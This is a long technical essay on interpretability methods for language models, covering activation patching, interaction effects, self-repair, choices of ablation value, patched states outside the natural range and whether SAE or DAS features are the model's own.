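Copying a clean activation into a corrupted run, as in the procedure described earlier, gives the pure effect, which doesn't contain the interaction (INT). *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* states that "INT has been present in every activation patching study," but its own proof contradicts this. The statement applies to studies that copy corrupted activations into a clean run, which is now the more common way to measure importance.

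The word "pure" can also mislead, because B's pure effect is its effect when everything else is as it was on the corrupted prompt, which is no more neutral a background than the clean prompt. Judea Pearl originally defined the natural indirect effect as what this paper calls the pure effect.

### Why the interaction arises in transformers

Every component of a transformer has a bypass. An attention head adds its output, h, to the residual stream, while the rest of the stream, r, carries on past it with the outputs of the other heads in the layer. The later layers receive only the sum and compute the output as Ψ(r + h). With primes for the corrupted prompt,

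natural effect = Ψ(r + h) − Ψ(r + h′),

pure effect = Ψ(r′ + h) − Ψ(r′ + h′).

If Ψ is affine, so that Ψ(z) = c + w·z, then both effects equal w·(h − h′). The bypass term cancels, so the interaction is zero however much the prompts differ.

The interaction between the component and the bypass does not cancel because Ψ is curved. If the stream were a single number and Ψ(z) = z², the natural effect would exceed the pure effect by 2(h − h′)(r − r′). *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* gives a general formula of the same form, in which the difference is the change in the component times the average curvature of Ψ between the four runs times the change in the bypass. The interaction is therefore small if the two prompts produce similar activations or if the later layers are nearly affine over that range.

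This matches how closely attention-head rankings based on the two effects agree. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, where the two prompts differ by one word, the rank correlation was 0.996. For sentences about who receives something, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used new names. With new names, the correlation fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium.

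Trained networks also differ from the artificial ones that researchers use to test circuit-finding methods. Of 129 small transformers compiled from known programs, 99 had essentially no interaction for any component on any input. A method could therefore do well on that benchmark and still perform poorly on a trained model.

### One head, two effects

In the task about recipients, GPT-2 Small reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The output is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". In the corrupted prompts, no name repeats. Wang and colleagues found a circuit for this task that contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, including name-mover heads that copy the right name to the output.

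| Head | Role | Pure effect | Interaction | Natural effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L8H6 | Steers name movers away from the repeated name | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 |
| L5H5 | Helps detect the repeated name | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 |

Copying the clean output of L9H9 (head 9 in layer 9) into the corrupted run raises the right name's lead by 2.575 logits, the largest pure effect of any head. Copying its corrupted output into the clean run lowers the lead by only 0.294 logits, the twelfth-largest drop among the heads. When the rest of the network has the clean prompt, other components make up for most of L9H9's lost contribution.

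L8H6 has the opposite pattern. Patching its clean output into a corrupted run doesn't help, because that run has no repeated name for the name movers to avoid. But corrupting L8H6 in the clean run does more damage than corrupting any other single head.

These figures are averages over 1,000 pairs of prompts, and a head's effect varies widely between pairs even when the direction of patching is fixed. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the pure effect across pairs is larger than the absolute value of its mean.

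### When removing more does less damage

Patching several heads together adds interactions among the heads themselves. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets of two or more, and each subset can contribute its own term to the joint effect, so effects measured one head at a time need not add up to the effect of removing a circuit.

In the same experiment, ablating all 26 circuit heads, by replacing their outputs with their corrupted values, lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, and the larger ablation had the smaller effect on 860 of the 1,000 pairs. Ablating the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already ablated, so those heads push the output toward the correct name in the first case and toward the wrong name in the second.

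This complicates the usual test of a circuit, which is to ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. That test measures the effect of the outside heads only while the circuit is intact.

### Redundant and backup causes

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* illustrates these cases with an example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit at once and either would have been enough to break the bottle, the shattering is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock arrives first, it preempts Billy's, which would have broken the bottle a moment later. The paper treats backup attention heads as a case of preemption.

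Ablation misses both the first cause and its backup when the backup is perfect. If Suzy's rock breaks a bottle that Billy's rock would otherwise have broken, stopping either one of them still leaves the bottle broken. Ablation finds the first cause only if the backup replaces less than the whole effect, and even then it misses the backup.

Patching in both directions, as the paper recommends, reveals overdetermination. In the network that takes the larger of B and C, B's natural effect is 0 but its pure effect is 1. Neither direction reveals a backup component that is inactive on both prompts, because copying its activation from one run to the other changes nothing.

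The 2024 paper acknowledged that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When an output has several causes, their effects usually add up, so each cause still has some effect of its own. Partial redundancy is easier to find. For example, GPT-2 Small has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* found that ablating one early MLP lowered the score for later years by 0.374 and ablating another lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops, because when only one MLP was ablated, the other made up for part of the loss.

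### Early work on self-repair

Interpretability researchers call it self-repair when other components compensate for an ablated one. Wang and colleagues noticed it in 2022, when they removed the name mover heads from GPT-2 Small and other heads took over. They suspected the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. *The Hydra Effect* then found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. Compensation was strongest at the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logits.

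Some of the compensation came from components that had been counteracting the ablated one. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributed 39% of the self-repair after removing the name movers to two heads that normally lower the score of the name the model is about to give. These heads lower it less when the name movers are gone.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual heads on ordinary training text. They measured each head's direct effect, which is the amount its output adds to the correct token's logit, and how far that logit fell when they ablated the head. Self-repair is the difference between the two, so if the direct effect is 0.5 and the logit falls by 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied widely from token to token.

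Part of the repair came from normalization rather than from later heads or MLPs responding to the removal. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves every other contribution larger. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this could account for about 30% of the repair, though they treat that figure as only a rough guide.

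Self-repair is easy to confuse with interaction, but it can occur without it. Rushing and Nanda describe a component that adds x to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the first lowers the logit by only 0.3x, because the second stops subtracting. This is self-repair by their definition, but the system is linear, so patching in either direction gives 0.3x and the interaction is zero. A component's total effect always includes later components' responses to it. There is an interaction only if the size of that total effect depends on the state of the rest of the network.

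### Is the compensation there before the ablation?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that compensating components already oppose the ablated component in the normal run, and that ablation removes what they were opposing rather than switching them on. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on true-or-false statements. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect of changing a statement from true to false.

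They then set these core neurons to a series of values, which they call doses. A dose of +1 is the neuron's normal value, −1 is its value on the matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. For a later component, they measured its contribution to the answer at each dose λ and fitted

contribution = own + γλ.

If γ is negative, the component contributes more as the core signal weakens. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two others, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

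This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least within the normal range of the core neurons. As Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't rule out other smooth curves. They also studied only one task and chose components whose output weights favoured or suppressed words related to truth.

Their scale also shows that ablation methods disagree because they apply different doses. Suppose a neuron's value is 3 on one statement and 1 on its partner, which has the opposite answer. Replacing the 3 with an average of 2 is a dose of 0, but setting it to zero is a dose of −2, well past the partner's value at −1. The same method also gives a different dose on every pair of statements.

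*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) attributes more of the repair to backup. It measures the release of suppressing heads separately from the response of all other components. In GPT-2 XL with ten heads ablated, the other components supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair, and with twenty or more ablated they supplied at least twice as much as the released heads. This doesn't refute Ahmad and colleagues, because some of those other components could also have been responding in proportion all along. The same paper found compensation when some heads' weights were stored at low precision and the heads were left running, so ablation isn't the only cause of self-repair.

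### Finding a backup by removing what it backs up

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a head's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model may not distinguish an inactive backup from an irrelevant head. Their method therefore ablates each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of primary heads, and ranks heads by how much more effect their ablation has in the second case.

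In GPT-2 Small, removing the three name movers lowered the correct name's lead from 2.57 to 2.29. The method then achieved an AUROC of 0.941 in identifying the eight heads that Wang and colleagues had labelled as backups, compared with 0.665 for the best score from the intact model. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40. The ranking therefore depended on which heads were removed, not just on how badly the model was damaged.

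However, the method requires knowing the primary heads in advance, and it was much weaker outside this circuit. Across twelve tests on four kinds of head, the average rank correlation between its scores and measured repair was 0.12.

### What an additive regression does with the interaction

A regression on random ablations reports a mixture of the natural and pure effects. Suppose a researcher tosses one coin to decide whether L9H9 gets its clean or corrupted output, and another to decide the same for everything that bypasses it. If the bypass is clean with probability p, the formula of Marichal and Mathonet gives L9H9 a coefficient of

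pure effect + p × INT = 2.575 − 2.281p.

This is the pure effect at p = 0 and the natural effect at p = 1. At p = 0.5 it is 1.43, which is not L9H9's effect in either state.

If each head is switched on or off independently at random, a head's coefficient includes every interaction that involves it, multiplied by the probability that all the other heads in that interaction are on. If each head is on 90% of the time, an interaction between two heads counts at 90% of its size, and one among ten heads at 39%. Adding the product of two heads' on/off indicators to the regression separates their interaction from their individual effects, but the number of possible products grows very quickly with the number of heads.

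On ordinary prompts, the head and its bypass change together, so the data contain only Y(a) and Y(a′). A regression on the head alone therefore attributes the total effect to the head, including the direct effect that bypasses it.

When an ablation's effect depends on the prompt, another error can arise, even if the ablations are random. *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2021) shows that when each unit receives at most one of several treatments, the coefficient on one treatment can include the effects of another. Suppose ablating head P never changes the output, while ablating head Q lowers it by 2 on geography prompts and has no effect on cooking prompts. A researcher ablates P on 10% of the geography prompts and Q on another 50%, and reverses these rates for cooking. If the two topics are equally common, a regression that controls for topic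 gives P a coefficient of −0.15.

Using the same ablation rates for both topics, or letting each head's effect differ by topic in the regression, would remove this error. The error can also be small in practice. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found little of it in a well-known experiment on class sizes, even though the effects varied considerably between schools.

### Remove the interaction or report it?

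One way to exclude the interaction is to rank attention heads by their pure effects, but this misses heads that work only in combination. Nine heads in the GPT-2 Small circuit help detect the repeated name. All nine rank in the top 26 by natural effect, but only one does by pure effect.

Using more similar prompts also shrinks the interaction, and it can hide the same heads. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, a name still repeats, so the heads that detect repetition do much the same thing in both runs. L5H5 ranks second by natural effect when the corrupted prompt uses new names, but drops out of the top 26 when the names are swapped. Patching a whole group as one component avoids having to divide the effect among its members, though the group still interacts with the rest of the network.

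Some sources of interaction are worth removing. For example, the rescaling of the residual stream makes it harder to measure how later heads respond to an ablation. When Gong and colleagues held the rescaling fixed, their AUROC for finding the backup heads rose from 0.941 to 0.983.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* recommends the other response, which is to report the interaction as a finding. This requires only two patched runs per component instead of one. The interaction is negative if the component matters less when the rest of the network has the clean prompt, and positive if it matters more.

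But the sign of an interaction doesn't identify which other components cause it. The paper associates negative interactions with backup, yet three of the backup heads with negative interactions had almost the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. Another backup head, L10H2, had an interaction of only −0.07, but its natural effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were removed. Finding such relationships requires ablating components together, and 144 heads already make 10,296 pairs.

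Reporting both effects is the better default. Researchers need a head's natural effect if they plan to remove it from a working model, and its pure effect if they want to know whether it can restore a lost behaviour. They need both to explain the circuit. Of the 144 heads, L9H6 ranks second by pure effect and 142nd by natural effect, while L8H6 ranks 133rd by pure effect and first by natural effect.

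## Is a patched activation a state the network could reach, and is it the feature it is named for?

An attention head's natural and pure effects come from copying its activation between two particular prompts. Researchers often skip the second prompt and report what happens when they switch the head off. But switching it off can mean setting its activation to any of several values. If those values lead to different outputs, consistency fails, because a head that is off has no single potential outcome.

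### What takes the activation's place

Researchers commonly replace an activation in one of four ways. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Resample ablation uses its value on a randomly chosen prompt. Counterfactual ablation uses its value on a matched prompt that lacks the information the task requires. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) adds optimal ablation, which uses the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to those of the intact model.

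They argue that a replacement deletes information about the prompt and may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Suppose a component outputs 1 on prompts about Turkey and 0 on prompts about France. Setting it to 0 on a prompt about Turkey replaces the correct signal with the one for France. A value of 0.5 might come closer to giving no information.

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 Small's attention heads and MLPs, using the task of identifying who receives something. They measured damage by how much ablation changed the model's predictions.

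| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of this method's damage (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 88.9% |

For the median component, setting the activation to the best constant did about a ninth as much damage as setting it to zero. Neither value depends on the prompt, so Li and Janson attribute the difference to spoofing.

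However, a constant can still carry information about the task. If B in the toy network were 1 on every prompt, optimal ablation would leave it at 1 and find no effect, even though the output, 2·B, depends only on B. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that, of the older methods, zero ablation removes both a head's average output and its variation around that average, while mean ablation removes only the variation. Zero ablation is therefore better for testing whether a task needs the component at all, and mean ablation is better for testing whether the task depends on how the component's output varies between prompts.

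Replacing an activation with zero or with its average has similar effects when the average is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (2025) ablated units involved in grammar by both methods. In five models with average activations near zero, the resulting drops in accuracy correlated at 0.988–0.999. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, where the averages are often well away from zero. Even in GPT-2, different replacements can identify the same component as most important. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the first MLP ranked first for recalling facts whether the replacement was zero, an average or a value from another prompt.

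Counterfactual ablation also comes in different versions. Li and Janson took replacement values from matched prompts with random new names, and these did only slightly more damage than the best constant. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), the replacement values pointed towards a wrong answer and lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B more than zeros or averages did.

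Even "set head 5 to zero" can describe two different edits. A matrix at the end of each attention layer mixes the outputs of its heads before they are added to the residual stream, so only zeroing before this mixing isolates one head. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared this edit with zeroing the corresponding numbers after the mixing, an easy mistake to make in code. On a copying task, the effects of the two edits had a correlation of 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

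The type of intervention also affects which methods appear to perform well. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) found that gradient-based methods that were good at finding important components when tested by patching did much worse when tested by zeroing.

### States that no prompt produces

Even an exactly specified replacement can put the network in a state it never reaches by itself, such as A = 1 with B = 0 in the toy network when v is zero.

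*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, by Grant and colleagues, shows how hard it is to keep patched activations within the network's natural states. Suppose the natural states of two activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Patching the second activation from the state (0, 1) into the state (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that patching single activations is certain to stay among the natural states only if every combination of the activations' values occurs naturally. This is the positivity condition, so a regression would have no data for the same edits that leave the natural range.

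They then measured how far three common methods move activations in language models of the Llama family. One method adds the difference between two class averages, and another replaces an activation with its SAE reconstruction. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), uses gradient descent to find directions that, when patched, change the output as a hypothesised variable would. They used the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one cloud would have to travel to match another cloud. For all three methods, the edited states were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural states were from each other. This was true of the SAE reconstructions even though no feature had been altered.

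Distance alone does not make an edit misleading. If the next layer's weights map a direction to zero, moving along it does not change that layer's output, so claims about that output still hold. Similarly, if the later layers use only a variable's sign, patching it from 5 to 1 leaves the output unchanged, even if the combination of that 1 with the other activations is new. Grant and colleagues stress that whether an edit is harmful depends on the claim, since an edit can leave the final output unchanged and still alter the computation in the layers between.

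They call a divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, which is a unit or direction that is inactive on natural states but affects the output after the edit. In their example, four activations feed three hidden units, and a positive total from those units means class A. The third unit computes

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

The natural states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The third unit outputs zero for all four. Adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network now outputs A, as the researcher would have predicted, but the entire score of 0.5 comes from the third unit.

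Grant and colleagues conclude that the edit works only by activating this hidden pathway. That conclusion is too strong even for their own example, because the same edit to the second B state makes the network output A through the first hidden unit, which also produces the score for the natural A state (1, 0, 1, 0). As confirmation, they report that the effect disappears when they move the edited state to the nearest mixture of natural A states. But that mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), halfway between the two A states. The network doesn't classify it as A, and an average of natural states isn't always a state the network can reach.

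A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extended version of the example, the edited state gives class A when a context variable is below 0.75 and a third class, C, when it is above. With these weights, natural states give C only above 1.25. A test that used only values below 0.75 would miss this difference. Nobody can test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend trying several and reporting how far the edit moved the activations.

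### Keeping the edit close to natural states

Their remedy adds a penalty to DAS training. For each patch, they average natural states that already have the values the patch is meant to produce, and penalise the difference between the patched state and that average. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without making the patches less accurate. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on the penalty alone lowered the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%.

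The directions also worked better on classes left out of training. Across runs, divergence during training accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy on the new classes. That figure itself comes from a regression on observed data. Grant and colleagues changed the whole training objective, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of divergence.

They acknowledge that reducing divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways, and that they have no general method for identifying the harmful cases. The penalty also needs natural examples of the intended state, and the dataset for the language-model task contained so few that they had to generate more. If no prompt can produce the combination, there is nothing to average, so the penalty can't be used where positivity fails completely.

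### A direction that works through a dormant path

Dormant paths are a particular risk when a researcher patches a direction and not a whole component. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden activations,

h = (x, 0, x),

and computes the output as 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃. So h₁ varies with the input but has no effect, h₂ could have an effect but is always zero, and h₃ carries the signal.

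Suppose a researcher patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction that weights h₁ and h₂ equally and ignores h₃. The steps are:

1. The hidden states are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1).
2. Their difference is (4, 0, 4), and the part of it along the chosen direction is (2, 2, 0).
3. Adding that part to the second state gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2·2 + 1·1 = 5.

The patch makes the network produce the same output as it would for an input of 5, although it leaves h₃ at 1. The difference in h₁ determines the size of the edit, and h₂ transmits the edit to the output. Patching either activation alone would not change the output, because h₁ is disconnected from the output and h₂ is the same on both inputs.

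Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small on the task about recipients. Using pairs of prompts that differed only in which name came first, they searched with DAS for a direction that encoded the order of the names. They searched the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and the residual stream just after it. The table shows the percentage of the right name's lead that each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the wrong name was ahead on average.

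| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at that location | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction, minus the part that later weights ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |

For the residual stream, "later weights" means those that determine where the name mover heads attend. Patching one direction in the MLP had a large effect, while patching the whole layer slightly favored the right name. Removing the part of that direction that the MLP's output matrix discards eliminated most of the patch's effect. The matrix maps 3,072 dimensions to 768, so it discards at least three quarters of them.

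Another interpretation is that the MLP contains two real signals about name order that normally cancel, and that the patch separated them. Makelov and colleagues admit they have no definition of the true explanation that would settle this. But they consider cancellation unlikely, partly because they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They also expect such directions in any MLP that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream, and it would be surprising if all those MLPs were part of the mechanism.

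### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that the results Makelov et al. call illusions are facts about how networks represent information in combinations of activations, and that the test for an illusion also rejects good explanations.

They show this on the copying network. The activation h₃ carries the signal, and patching it raises the output from 1 to 5. But its direction, (0, 0, 1), includes a component that the output weights map to zero. Removing that component leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this remainder raises the output only to 1.8, a fifth of the full increase, so h₃ counts as an illusion under the proposed test.

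Wu and colleagues did not rescale the remainder to length one, as Makelov and colleagues do. Rescaling restores the full effect and brings the output back to 5, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the loss even larger. Even with rescaling, the test can't distinguish h₃ from the supposedly illusory direction. Only one direction in this network affects the output, so both leave the same remainder and both pass. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because rotating its hidden layer swaps the two directions. In a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream.

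The reply also questions the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts. Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to find anything, since successful searches often reach about 85%. A patch that moves the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half its lead over the wrong name without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that several components usually share a signal, so a component is important if patching it removes half the lead, even if that alone can't change the answer.

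Makelov and colleagues also found directions in GPT2-XL that changed where the model said a landmark is, again in MLP layers where patching the whole layer did almost nothing. They argue that this helps explain why editing a layer's weights can change a fact that the layer doesn't store. The reply is more convincing here, because each direction came from a single pair of facts, so the search only had to find a way to make the model repeat one known answer. A direction that works on one pair may not carry any general information about landmarks.

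Both groups agree on where the model represents name order. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS, it changed about 70% of answers when applied to the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% when applied to the MLP. Their criticism is a good reason not to rely on the ignored-part test alone, but it doesn't explain why patching the whole MLP had no such effect or why the search succeeded with random weights. These two results are better evidence that the MLP direction is not part of the model's usual mechanism.

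### Which features are the model's own?

A patch within the natural range may still change something other than the feature it is named for. For SAE features, the first problem is the dictionary itself. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAEs of different sizes find the same features. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and used two on Gemma 2 2B.

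Leask and colleagues' method, SAE stitching, inserts features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the rebuilt activations improve, the feature contains information that the smaller SAE lacked. If they get worse, the smaller SAE already had that information and the stitched one now includes it twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so they classified a feature as new if its cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE was below a cutoff, 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma. The share of new features that Lin and Liu cite, about a third, therefore depends on the cutoff as well as on the two SAEs.

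A larger SAE dictionary may merge features as well as add missing ones. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could have six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE could have nine, one for each combination, and use only one. Training rewards having few active features, so it favours the nine. To look for such merging, Leask and colleagues trained further SAEs on the feature directions of an SAE. A feature for Einstein separated into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

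The choice of dictionary affects what an ablation means. With the six-feature dictionary, a researcher can remove "blue" from every blue shape. The nine-feature dictionary has no "blue" feature, and ablating "blue square" leaves blue circles unchanged. Both ablations are well defined and have measurable effects, but "the effect of the model's blue feature" is undefined until someone chooses a dictionary. Leask and colleagues consider the choice of size subjective, and suggest trying several sizes and using the one that suits the task.

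An edit to one feature can change others, because a dictionary with more features than dimensions can't keep them all at right angles. If two unit-length feature directions have a cosine of 0.3, raising one feature by 10 raises the activation's projection on the other by 3. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (*Superposition Without Interference?*, 2026) proved a limit on how much such overlap can distort the output in a linear model of features. They then penalised overlap when training an SAE, and fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B with the SAE built in. When they replaced a feature for the name Mike with one for the prefix "aqua", the model wrote about Aquaman and still solved the maths problem it was given.

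The penalty didn't noticeably lower the model's accuracy on maths problems. But the fine-tuning changed the network, so the method can build a model whose features are easier to edit separately. It doesn't show which features the original Gemma used.

### When any algorithm fits

Researchers who search for a concept have even more freedom than those who take features from a dictionary. In causal abstraction, they propose an algorithm and look for an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations as new variables. They then swap one of those variables between two inputs, convert the result back into activations and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy. DAS is the version with a linear map.

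Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

- There are at most countably many inputs, as with finite strings of text.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
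- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to represent the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are mild. Nikolaou and colleagues' result on distinct activations supports the second one for transformers. If every input produces a distinct state, a flexible enough map can act as a lookup table. It identifies the two inputs from their states and selects a state that produces the output the algorithm requires. The map then contains the algorithm's variables, whether or not the network computes anything like them.

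Experiments showed that such maps can be learned. Sutter and colleagues used the task about recipients and an algorithm with one internal variable, which records the order of the names. With a reversible neural network as the map, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on Pythia language models with random weights, which can't do the task. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. In another experiment, a small network received two pairs of inputs and had to detect when the inputs matched in both pairs or in neither. Linear maps matched the expected algorithm poorly at the last layer, but the flexible map matched it almost perfectly at every layer.

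The one exception was an algorithm that copies the first input and then computes the answer, for which accuracy stayed near 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a map that was too small, since the information did seem to be present in the activations. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but training may not find it.

The obvious restriction is to allow only linear maps. On the larger Pythia models, these came close to a perfect match only after training, as one would hope. But the restriction assumes that the network encodes its variables linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some features are not linear. They call it a dilemma that linear maps may miss real variables while unrestricted maps can find variables that aren't there. Allowing only linear maps isn't a complete safeguard either, because the direction that Makelov and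 colleagues found in an MLP with random weights was linear.

Earlier research on probes never settled the same problem, but it produced partial solutions, such as checking how much a probe can memorise and reporting its accuracy together with its complexity. A researcher can also run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the map does equally well there, its success is little evidence about what training produced. Testing on new examples is necessary but may not be enough, since Sutter and colleagues already measured accuracy on examples left out of training. A harder test would use different names, sentence structures or tasks.

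### From an edit to a concept

Suppose a researcher patches a direction labelled "harm" and the model refuses a request it would otherwise have answered. The researcher can still conclude that the edit caused the refusal even if no prompt could produce the patched state and the label is wrong.

A researcher who claims that switching off the harm direction prevents refusal has to state the replacement value, or show that zero, the average and a value from a matched prompt all give similar results. Claiming that the model ordinarily refuses because of this direction requires evidence that the edit acted through a path that is active in normal runs. For example, the researcher could patch the whole component and check whether this activates any later units that are inactive on natural prompts.

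The claim that the model uses the concept of harm requires the most evidence. The direction has to represent harm and not something that accompanies it, such as the wording of harmful requests. The result also shouldn't depend on one dictionary or one very flexible map, and the effect should be specific to the concept. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* ablated the five heads that seemed most important for copying, which damaged copying on new examples far more than ablating matched random heads did. But when it compared the damage to copying with the damage to arithmetic, the five heads were hardly more specific than random ones (p = 0.078, and 0.274 in a rerun). This is good evidence that copying depends on those heads, but weak evidence that they are specific to copying, as the name "copying heads" would imply.
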